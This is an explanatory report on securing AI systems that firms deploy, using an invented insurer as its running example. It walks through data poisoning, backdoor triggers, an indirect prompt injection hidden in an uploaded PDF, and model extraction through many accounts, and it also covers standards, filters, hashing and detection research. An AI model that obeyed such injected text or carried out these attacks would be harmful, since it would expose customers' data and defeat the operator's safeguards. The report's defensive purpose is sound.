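# How businesses secure the AI systems they deploy, and how their own reports of it can be checked

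## What businesses deploy, how it can be attacked and what counts as protection

An AI system is software that uses a trained model to produce predictions, text or decisions. The model is a file of numbers that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. Companies use AI systems to answer customers, screen payments, read documents and write code. AI security is the part of cyber security that protects the model, the data behind it, and the accounts and programs connected to it. An organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or products is a deployer, whether it built the system, commissioned it or bought it.

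It is hard for outsiders to know how well businesses protect the AI systems they deploy, because most of the evidence is self-report, meaning a firm's own statements about its practices. These statements can also be ambiguous. A firm that says "our AI is secure" could be referring to a rented chatbot or to a model it trained itself, and it could mean that passwords are protected or that the system resists attacks that exist only because it learns from data. It helps to establish what a claim covers before asking whether it is true.

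### Three routes to an AI system

Wexcombe Mutual, an invented motor and home insurer with a few hundred staff, has one system from each of the usual routes.

Wexcombe bought its customer chatbot as a subscription. The chatbot runs on a language model (a model that reads and writes text) on someone else's servers, and Wexcombe never sees the model file. Wexcombe also commissioned a damage estimator, which proposes a repair cost from photographs of dented cars. A contractor trained it on Wexcombe's old claims. Wexcombe's two data scientists built a fraud model in-house, which scores every incoming claim. They started with a free public model and trained it further on past claims, so this system also has an outside supplier. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a handbook from the European telecommunications standards body, gives an example of a software company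 that builds a fraud-detection system in much the same way.

| | Chatbot (bought) | Damage estimator (commissioned) | Fraud model (in-house) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Out of reach | Wexcombe's old claims, with a copy at the contractor | Wexcombe's claims, plus whatever the public model learned from |
| Data it looks up | Wexcombe's policy documents and customer records | Wexcombe's parts price list | Wexcombe's claims database |
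| Model file | On the provider's servers | Depends on the contract | On Wexcombe's servers |
| Prompts (standing instructions) | Wexcombe's, on top of the vendor's | None | None |
| Connected tools | Customer database, email | Claims system | Payment system |
| Accounts | Staff and customer logins | Staff logins and the contractor's maintenance login | Data scientists and partner brokers |

A firm that buys an AI system cannot control the model or its training data, but it keeps much more control over the items in the lower half of the table. Wexcombe decides which documents the chatbot reads and what it may do in the customer database, and no vendor can make those decisions for it.

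### How the attacks work

Few of the common attacks require anyone to break into a system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach. Some have no special access. They can only send messages and read the replies, or they control a web page or PDF that the system will read later. Those with more access include people who can influence the training data, people who can tamper with a model file before the customer downloads it, and the firm's own staff.

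Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up, to make the model behave as the attacker wants. A dishonest garage could send Wexcombe many small, slightly inflated invoices. If the insurer paid them and recorded them as honest, next year's fraud model would learn to classify that garage's invoices as honest. ETSI's definition covers only training data, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply the term to documents a system consults while running, and this is the sense that matters to a firm with a bought chatbot.

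A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the fraud model might score every claim sensibly except those containing the words "nearside heron", which it would always pass. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't catch this, because no test claim would contain those words. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model file directly.

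In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input so that the model makes a mistake, without changing the model itself. For example, a claimant might retouch a photograph until the estimator prices a scratched door as a crushed one, or a fraudster might reword a claim until its score falls.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Language models are prone to it because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. In the direct form, a customer types the instructions to the chatbot. In the indirect form, the instructions are inside something the system reads. For example, a customer could upload a repair estimate with a line of white text on a white background that tells the chatbot to email back the addresses of ten other policyholders. The harm depends on the connected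 tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Wexcombe lets partner brokers check claims against the fraud model through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange data. Someone with a broker's login could send fifty thousand invented claims, record the scores and train an imitation on them. The commercial loss might be small, but the thief would have a private copy to practise evading the fraud model.

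An attacker can also use a model's answers to learn about the people in its training data. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training set. Model inversion means reconstructing sensitive details from the model's outputs. If Wexcombe trained a model only on personal-injury claims, anyone who worked out that a neighbour's record was in the set would know that the neighbour had made such a claim. Language models also sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, especially rare or duplicated ones.

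An attack can also come through a compromised supplier, hidden in something the firm chose to obtain. The public model that Wexcombe's data scientists downloaded might contain a backdoor, or code that runs on their machines when they open the file. A plug-in for the chatbot could do similar damage.

In practice, one attack can fit several of these names. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an injection that is placed in a poisoned reference document and disguised with unusual characters. It makes the system reveal its instructions and then uses a tool that has too many permissions. A firm reporting this attack on a form would have trouble choosing a category.

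### General cyber security and AI-specific practice

Passwords, backups, software updates and restricted administrator rights are general cyber security. An AI-specific practice is a measure a firm adopts because the system uses AI, such as scanning training data for poisoned records or testing whether a chatbot follows hidden instructions.

Wexcombe's IT manager might say that the insurer secures its AI the same way it secures everything else. There is a good deal of truth in this. A thief can steal the fraud model far more easily by copying the file from a badly protected server than by sending fifty thousand queries, and ordinary login rules on that server are the defence against such copying. The contractor's maintenance account can be protected like any other account. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) takes a similar view. Its *Code of Practice for the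 Cyber Security of AI* (2025) classes AI security as a subset of cyber security, and DSIT asks firms to treat the document as an addendum to its general code for software.

The answer fails when an attack comes through a channel that the firm opened on purpose. The crooked garage's invoices are valid invoices. The PDF with the white text comes from a logged-in customer, and the chatbot opens it with permissions that Wexcombe granted. A password or a firewall has nothing to block in either case. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang draw roughly the same boundary in their survey. They include SQL injection, an old attack in which someone inserts database commands into a web form, only when a language model writes the database commands or when untrusted text from the database ends up in a model's prompt.

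So the IT manager's claim is fairly strong for a chatbot that only exchanges messages with users, but it gets weaker as the system reads more outside documents and operates more tools. Security companies seem to hear the claim often. In the survey behind DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), around half of providers said interest was limited because clients think their existing measures are enough, or underestimate the likelihood or impact of a breach. Those providers sell the extra measures, so their view of what clients underestimate deserves somewhat less weight.

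The overlap also makes security practices hard to count. Access control means software-enforced rules on which people and programs may use, change or copy something. If Wexcombe protects its fraud model with the same access control as its payroll, it can truthfully report no AI-specific practice and still be better protected than a rival with a detailed AI policy and a server without access control.

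### The UK Code and the European standard

The closest thing to an agreed list of what deployers should do began in Britain. In the summer of 2024, DSIT asked for views on a plan to write a voluntary code and then base a global standard on it. It received 123 responses. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of those who answered the question on this plan supported it. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted binding requirements immediately. DSIT published the Code on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles that range from staff training to the disposal of old models. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The provisions of the two documents match almost word for word.

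Both divide most of the work between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure. Data custodians, who control permissions for the data and its integrity, also have duties. One company can hold several roles. Wexcombe is both developer and operator of its fraud model, because retraining a downloaded model counts as adapting it. For the chatbot, DSIT's table of common cases would make Wexcombe an operator, because it only uses a third party's AI. That seems right for a chatbot used as supplied, but it is less clear once Wexcombe has written its own standing instructions and connected its customer database, which looks a lot like adapting a system.

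Developers have to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. They have to document where any public training data came from, ideally with the web address and date, so that they can check whether they used a site later reported as poisoned. They also have to release cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file) for the model components they share. They have to do development work in a separate environment, and those who offer an API have to put controls on it, such as a query rate limit, which slows extraction.

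Operators must test a system before deploying it, log what the system and its users do, adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and tell users where their data goes. An operator who chooses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing. Developers and operators must both keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, vet outside providers, and re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. They must also give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, a rule called least privilege that applies to people as well as programs.

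Both texts are voluntary, and within them "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators *shall* keep logs but only *should* analyse them, so a firm whose logs nobody reads has met the requirement. Using independent security testers is also only a recommendation. Operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, which gives them wide discretion. Yet developers and operators *shall* ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, which nobody can currently promise. ETSI largely acknowledges this a page later, in a provision noting that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies.

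ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 as version 2.1.1. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Adoption and endorsement do not make it law. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as supporting the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for it. DSIT wrote in July 2026 that it would shortly update the original British Code to match the standard. A separate ETSI document sets out the method for checking whether a firm conforms.

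### Four levels of a claim

When a firm says it has a control, it may mean that a policy exists, that the control is installed, that it covers every relevant system, or that it stops attacks. Least privilege at Wexcombe shows how much these claims can differ.

The policy, written in the security handbook, is that AI systems receive only the permissions their task requires. Anyone can verify that the policy exists by reading the handbook, but its presence there doesn't show that any engineer has read it.

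The control is installed only once somebody has changed a setting. At Wexcombe, an engineer has restricted the chatbot's database account so that it can read only the logged-in customer's record. The account's configuration is the evidence that the control is installed.

Wexcombe falls short on coverage. The contractor's maintenance login can still change anything in the claims folder. The marketing team has also signed up for an AI writing assistant and given it access to a shared mailbox, but nobody has listed the assistant. A firm can't vouch for coverage without a complete list of its systems, so the inventory requirement in the Code and the standard is more important than it sounds.

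A tester has to attack the control to find out whether it works. The tester uploads the PDF with the white text. The chatbot follows the hidden instruction and requests the other policyholders' addresses, but the database rejects the request. The injection worked on the model but didn't expose the addresses, because the limit is in the database and not in the chatbot's instructions.

The four levels shouldn't be read as a ladder, because the restriction on the chatbot's account works and still does nothing about the contractor's login. A claim that a measure works should also say what it works against. A restricted database account protects other customers' records, but it doesn't stop someone from talking the chatbot into promising a refund. Survey questions rarely go into this much detail. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), about a quarter of the UK businesses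 that were using, adopting or considering AI reported having practices or processes to manage its security risks. Wexcombe could have answered yes because of the handbook alone.

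## Protecting training data and reference data from poisoning

An invoice from a dishonest garage goes through several steps before it can distort Wexcombe's fraud model. It arrives by email, a claims handler enters it in the claims database, a data scientist exports the year's claims to a file, and a training program reads the file. Somebody could alter the data at any of these steps, and each needs a different safeguard. The documents that Wexcombe's chatbot looks up go through fewer steps, because the chatbot reads them directly and no model is trained on them.

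In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published joint guidance on AI data security with its British and New Zealand counterparts and three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Much of the advice is careful record-keeping, which means knowing where each item of data came from, detecting any change to it, and controlling who can make changes.

### Choosing sources

The agencies' first recommendation is to use authoritative sources and track provenance, which means recording where data came from and what people have done to it. They describe two weaknesses in public datasets that an attacker can exploit without breaking into any system. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and when the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and decide what the next downloader receives. The agencies say that controlling enough addresses to poison such a dataset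 often costs about $1,000, and in one case $60. Other sources, such as Wikipedia, publish snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make false edits too close to a snapshot for volunteers to correct them first. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Ordinary web pages are harder to vouch for because nobody curates them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment under an article would end up in a language model's training data. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of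 pages would yield a poisoned document. Someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Text placed through advertisements, by contrast, never reached the training data.

Firms that train on their own records are less exposed to poisoning. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% said outsiders could access it. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually also needs to submit the trigger later, and outsiders could do both in only 4.7% of cases. Academic papers on poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker controls 10–30% of the data, but that much control was rare in this sample.

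The 6.6% probably underestimates exposure. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, only 47.1% said they used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Across the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models (trained them further on their own data), so they also inherited whatever those models had learned. The questionnaire also grouped a company's clients with its employees, so a policyholder or garage whose paperwork becomes training data may not be counted as an outsider. At Wexcombe, that paperwork is the most likely route for poisoning. The answers are self-reports from 2023 and don't show how often poisoning happens. The figures on that come from surveys in which firms say whether they were victims.

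For web data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if many separate sites carry it. Wexcombe could similarly compare each invoice with the parts price list and with what other garages charge for the same repair. This would catch a crude overcharge, but not one within the normal range.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger datasets were safer. In October 2025, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained the start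 of a normal document, a trigger phrase and then random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what a deployer does. They fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model on data that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

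However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.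 The backdoor can therefore survive clean training. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents were short and held about as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier study. The 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor under test conditions, but that number shouldn't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

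Whether poisoning succeeds can depend on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, as well as on the number of poisoned documents. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models trained with 50 or 100 poisoned examples. The models in each pair differed only in learning rate, and all 16 successful attacks were on models trained at the higher rate.

Recent research casts doubt on the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners to outnumber poisoned examples with clean data when the poisoned examples are few. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data gave little protection in this situation. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can even make things worse. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every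 request for a list contained the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists produced without the name or the German instruction, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They attribute this to the contrast provided by the clean examples, which lets the model connect the behaviour with the name.

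Suppose Wexcombe's contractor receives a new batch of labelled photographs for the damage estimator, trains a trial model on that batch alone and finds nothing wrong. The batch could still plant a backdoor once the contractor mixes it with the old claims, so the trial has to use the full mixture.

### What a spot check can find

The obvious precaution is to have somebody read a random sample. Suppose that k of the N documents in a collection are poisoned. One document drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − k/N. If a reviewer draws n documents, the chance that all of them are clean is about (1 − k/N)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about

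1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, a reviewer has to read about 12,000 documents. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is approximately 3N/k, where N is the total number of documents and k is the number poisoned.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned document on sight. If reviewers recognise only some of them, the chance of a detection falls:

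| Documents read (250 poisoned in 1,000,000) | Reviewer recognises all | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 53% | 31% | 7% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

An invoice that is £80 too high is harder to recognise than a document that ends in gibberish, so the right-hand column is probably too favourable for that kind of error.

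Because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, larger collections are harder to check by sampling. The 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on about 260 billion tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, a reviewer would have to read about 3 million of the 260 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing one of the 250 poisoned ones. Wexcombe needs a much smaller sample. If the garage has placed 60 false invoices among 40,000 claims, a sample of about 2,000 has the same chance of including one, though somebody still has to notice it.

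If a reviewer who can recognise poison finds none in a sample of 1,000 documents from a million, it is unlikely that more than about 3,000 of the million are poisoned. That upper limit is still twelve times the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

Finding one poisoned item, however, can help find others, because poisoned items often resemble one another. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that uses confirmed examples to find other poisoned images in a collection. In several tests it found most of the poisoned images from two confirmed ones, though it needed about five when the clean images used for comparison were less evenly chosen. In a harder test it found about half of the 250 poisoned images. If Wexcombe confirms one false invoice, it should review every claim from that garage before it draws another random sample.

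### Hashes, signatures and change logs

Because people can't read every record, a firm needs safeguards that apply to all of them. Hashing does this with little computation. When Wexcombe's data scientist exports the claims, a program can compute the file's hash and store it somewhere else. The training program computes the hash again before it starts, and if the two differ, the file has changed. The agencies recommend the same check for downloaded datasets. The publisher attaches a hash to each item, and the downloader discards any item that no longer matches, which guards against altered content at lapsed web addresses.

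A digital signature adds the identity of whoever made or approved a version. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Under the joint guidance, the original dataset carries a signature, and whoever makes a revision signs it. The history goes into an append-only ledger, a log where entries can be added but not changed. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the firm should abort the run and audit the whole database.

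These measures protect data only after it is first hashed. The garage's invoice was false when it arrived, so checking its hash won't reveal the problem. Hash checks also can't distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate one if the person making the change has permission to compute a new hash.

Access rights limit how many people have that permission. In the fraud model's data, the sensitive field is the label that marks a past claim as honest or fraudulent. Wexcombe could let all claims handlers add claims but allow only two investigators to change a label. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list separation of duties and audit logs among the defences against insiders. At Wexcombe, separation of duties would mean that the investigator who changes labels doesn't also approve the training file. The audit log is useful only if the database administrator can't edit it and someone checks suspicious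 activity, such as one login changing 300 labels on a Sunday night.

### Removing outliers and duplicates

Filters are the only safeguard that might catch data that was already bad when it arrived. The agencies recommend software that removes statistically unusual records, duplicates and near-duplicates before each training run. Removing duplicates stops one document from gaining extra weight by being repeated, but an attacker can vary the wording. Graf and colleagues added a duplicate filter to their simulation, and it made no difference. A strict duplicate filter would also remove legitimate records from Wexcombe's data, where hundreds of honest bumper repairs look almost identical.

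Outlier filters have done badly in recent tests on text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a filter for odd wording, set to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on data contributed by the public, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. Both papers present attacks, so the researchers had a reason to choose poison that is hard to spot, but a competent attacker has the same reason.

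Poisoned documents are hard to filter out partly because there are so few of them. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that many filters work by comparing examples with one another, which becomes unreliable when one group is tiny. Filters can also raise too many false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of a million clean documents, it raises 50,000 false alarms, so even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flag in 200 would be right. Missed documents matter too, because if an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

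A firm can set the filter to remove more, but it will lose more good data. In one test, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter that automatically estimates how much to remove, caught every poisoned example in a collection that was one quarter poisoned, but it removed half of the collection, including a third of the clean examples. It could miss poisoned examples when there were few of them. If Wexcombe lost a third of its clean examples, they might include most of the unusual but honest claims, and the fraud model would then treat such claims as suspicious.

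The agencies' rule of thumb for live systems is that gradual change in performance is more likely to be drift, meaning that conditions have changed since the training data was collected, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can miss a gradual attack. The garage submits only a few slightly inflated invoices a month, which looks exactly like rising repair costs.

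Filtering and provenance each cover some of the other's gaps. A filter can flag a strange record from a trusted source. Provenance can show that 60 unremarkable invoices all came from the same garage, which a filter that checks each invoice separately would miss.

### Testing the trained model and keeping clean versions

If poisoned data gets through, a business can next look for its effects in the finished model. Ordinary accuracy tests help little, as the "nearside heron" example suggested. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models matched clean ones on standard tests of ability.

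A more direct method is to search for the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors and tested whether a defender could find the triggers. Their defender has the model file and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data. The most successful method was to insert about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and rank them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. Three more sophisticated search methods never found it.

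Half is optimistic, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. A defender would have to guess it, and a two-word phrase such as "nearside heron" wouldn't be in a list of single tokens. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. One labeled dangerous requests as safe in response to 97% of random tokens, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a model as suspect even if nobody finds a trigger, which seems a sensible rule for a buyer.

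In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for the same purpose that works on open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The scanner looks for three signals in how a model reacts internally to a trigger, and Microsoft says it rarely raises false alarms (The Hacker News, 2026). Hughes and colleagues note that a method published by Microsoft researcher Blake Bullwinkel and others assumes a single fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt. Wexcombe could scan a downloaded language model this way, but not the chatbot, because it has no access to the chatbot's model file.

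When a test finds a problem, the firm has to decide whether to repair the model or go back to an earlier one. Further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later round of clean training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor fade slowly under clean training, at a pace that depended on how they had planted it. Hu and colleagues found that the same type of training made almost no difference. The evidence on model size also conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found that larger models kept less of it. Nobody can currently predict which outcome a firm will get, so retraining from clean data is the safer choice.

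That depends on having clean data to return to. Wexcombe needs dated copies of the training file and of each model version, stored where the people who run the live system can't overwrite them. It also needs to know when the poisoning began. If the garage started submitting false invoices 14 months ago and Wexcombe keeps copies for only six months, every copy contains some of them. If Wexcombe also recorded the source of each claim, the data scientists could remove that garage's claims from the latest copy and retrain without restoring an older one.

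### Documents a chatbot looks up

Many firms don't train any models, so the data they need to protect is the collection their chatbot searches when it answers. When a customer asks about windscreen cover, Wexcombe's system finds the few documents that best match the question and passes them to the language model with the question. An attacker may need only one false page here, rather than 250 documents, if the search finds it. The page takes effect as soon as someone saves it to the collection. Deleting it also takes effect at once, provided that the firm clears any stored copies.

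The main defence is therefore to control who can add or edit documents. Wexcombe's policy wordings should come from one folder that only a handful of people can change, with a second person approving each change. Documents that customers upload should stay out of that collection and be visible only in the customer's own conversation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend approved source lists, labels that show where each passage came from, checks for out-of-date documents, and separate memory for each user, so that what one customer tells the chatbot can't influence its answers to another. Spot checks are also far more useful at this scale. If the collection has 600 documents, two employees can read them all and then review only the changes, which a nightly comparison of hashes will list.

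Other defences work when the system answers a question. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, describes several. The system can put the question to the model once for each document and take the majority answer. It can drop the documents that look least like the rest, ask a second language model whether each document is legitimate evidence, or re-sort the documents by relevance. Voting makes sense when many documents cover the same point, but Wexcombe's windscreen excess may appear in only one, and the correct answer would then be outvoted by answers from irrelevant documents. The outlier filter in *CamoDocs* removes the two documents least like the rest from every search, even when all of them are genuine. Re-sorting doesn't help if the attacker has written a highly relevant page.

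A poisoned document may contain a false fact, such as the wrong insurance excess, or hidden instructions to the chatbot. Hidden instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, and limits on what the chatbot can do with its tools reduce the damage. Those limits don't stop the chatbot from passing a false fact on to customers, and someone reading the conversation would see no sign that anything was wrong.

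### Records that an inspector can examine

Most of these safeguards leave records. In its Code, DSIT already asks developers for some of them, such as hashes and the sources of public training data. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists a log of changes to system prompts and other settings. A careful deployer would also keep signed versions of its datasets, reports of what each filter removed and at what setting, spot-check sheets with sample sizes and findings, results of backdoor tests, and evidence that someone has restored an old version.

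An inspector can test many of these measures without taking the firm's word. At Wexcombe, the inspector could recompute the hash of the training file and compare it with the one in the log, or pick 20 records at random and ask where each came from. Asking the firm to restore last March's model would quickly show whether the copies exist. For the spot checks, the inspector would need the sample size to calculate how much poisoning could have been missed, because "We reviewed a sample and found no poisoning" could refer to 50 records or 12,000.

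Records written after the event are weaker evidence. A firm can compute hashes the day before an inspection, and they will match the data even if it was altered earlier. Dates held by an outside party, such as a timestamping service or the contractor's copy of the log, make it harder to pass off late records as earlier ones. For anything a firm buys, the records come from the supplier. The agencies suggest that buyers require a certificate stating that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a supplier could truthfully sign one without having checked the data.

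Records also can't show whether a filter catches poison that nobody has found. To test this, the inspector can add 20 fake invoices to a copy of the training file and run Wexcombe's filter on it. If the filter finds only two, Wexcombe can still truthfully write on a form that it screens its training data, but most false invoices from a real garage would get through.

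## Controlling who and what can use a model

Wexcombe's partner brokers can check a claim against the fraud model before they submit it. Most of the controls between a broker and the model are ones a payroll system would also have. They matter more for AI systems because every answer from a model reveals a little about how it works, and because some AI systems can also take actions.

### One request from start to finish

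A clerk at a brokerage wants to check a claim for a stolen van. The clerk passes the identity check by logging in with a password and a code from a phone. Wexcombe's system then looks up the clerk's role. A broker may ask for scores on claims their brokerage handles, but may not see other firms' claims, change a label or download the model.

The brokerage's software also has to identify itself, with either an API key or a token. An API key is a long secret string that works until somebody cancels it. A token is a signed pass that lists what the caller may do and expires after a set time. If a programmer publishes a key by accident, a thief may be able to use it for months, while a token that expires after 15 minutes is much less useful to steal.

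The request next reaches the gateway, a program that should be the only route to the model. The gateway checks the token and counts the brokerage's requests. If the brokerage has already reached its rate limit of 200 requests that day, the gateway refuses the new one. Otherwise it forwards the claim to the model, returns the score and logs the time, the account, the claim and the score.

Any of these steps can fail. A thief with a valid token looks the same as the broker. If nine clerks share one login, the log can't show which of them made a request. The gateway is useless if the model's server also answers requests that bypass it. This mistake is common enough that outsiders find such servers by scanning the internet. IBM (2026), announcing its annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, listed the most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications as compromised APIs, applications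 or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), neither of which is unique to AI.

### The model file, the prompt and the training pipeline

Rate limits don't stop a thief from copying the model file. At Wexcombe, only the live server, which reads the file, and the two data scientists, who replace it, need access. The IT staff can back up the server with an encrypted copy of the file that they can't open.

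Wexcombe needs tight control over edits to the chatbot's standing instructions, because one changed sentence could alter the answers to every customer within minutes. The instructions should never contain a password or an API key, because users can often get a language model to repeat its instructions.

One person should have permission to train a new version of the fraud model and another should have permission to put it into service. Anyone with both permissions could single-handedly replace the live model, and Wexcombe's separation of duties over labels and training files would offer little protection.

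### Making a copy expensive

Copying a model through its API, known as model extraction, takes many queries, so limiting queries makes it harder. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a copier by its query budget (how many calls it can make), its data budget (how many different prompts it has) and what the API lets it see. The paper limits only queries and prompts, and doesn't count anything the copier does on its own computers, including training the copy.

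If a copier needs Q answers and has a accounts, each limited to r queries a day, collecting them takes

Q / (a × r) days.

With a limit of 200 scores a day per login, a thief using one broker's login would need 250 days to collect 50,000 scores from Wexcombe's fraud model. With 25 logins, it would take 10 days. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the business checks who can open an account.

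Fifty thousand queries may also be more than the thief needs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, very closely with a moderate number of queries. Many fraud models are of this kind. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on APIs that return scores, notes that Tramèr and colleagues fitted their copies to those scores. Wexcombe could return only "pay" or "refer" instead of a score such as 0.8317. Each answer would then be less useful to a thief, but also to an honest broker who wants to know how close a claim came to the threshold.

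The largest documented cases concern language models, where training one model on another's answers is usually called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 exchanges per account.

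In a later, larger case, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or roughly 850 each. A legitimate company using an automated coding tool could plausibly send that many from one account, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would also have blocked paying customers.

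The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in an extraction attack looks plausible, and evidence of the attack builds up only over many queries. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. Banning accounts has limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

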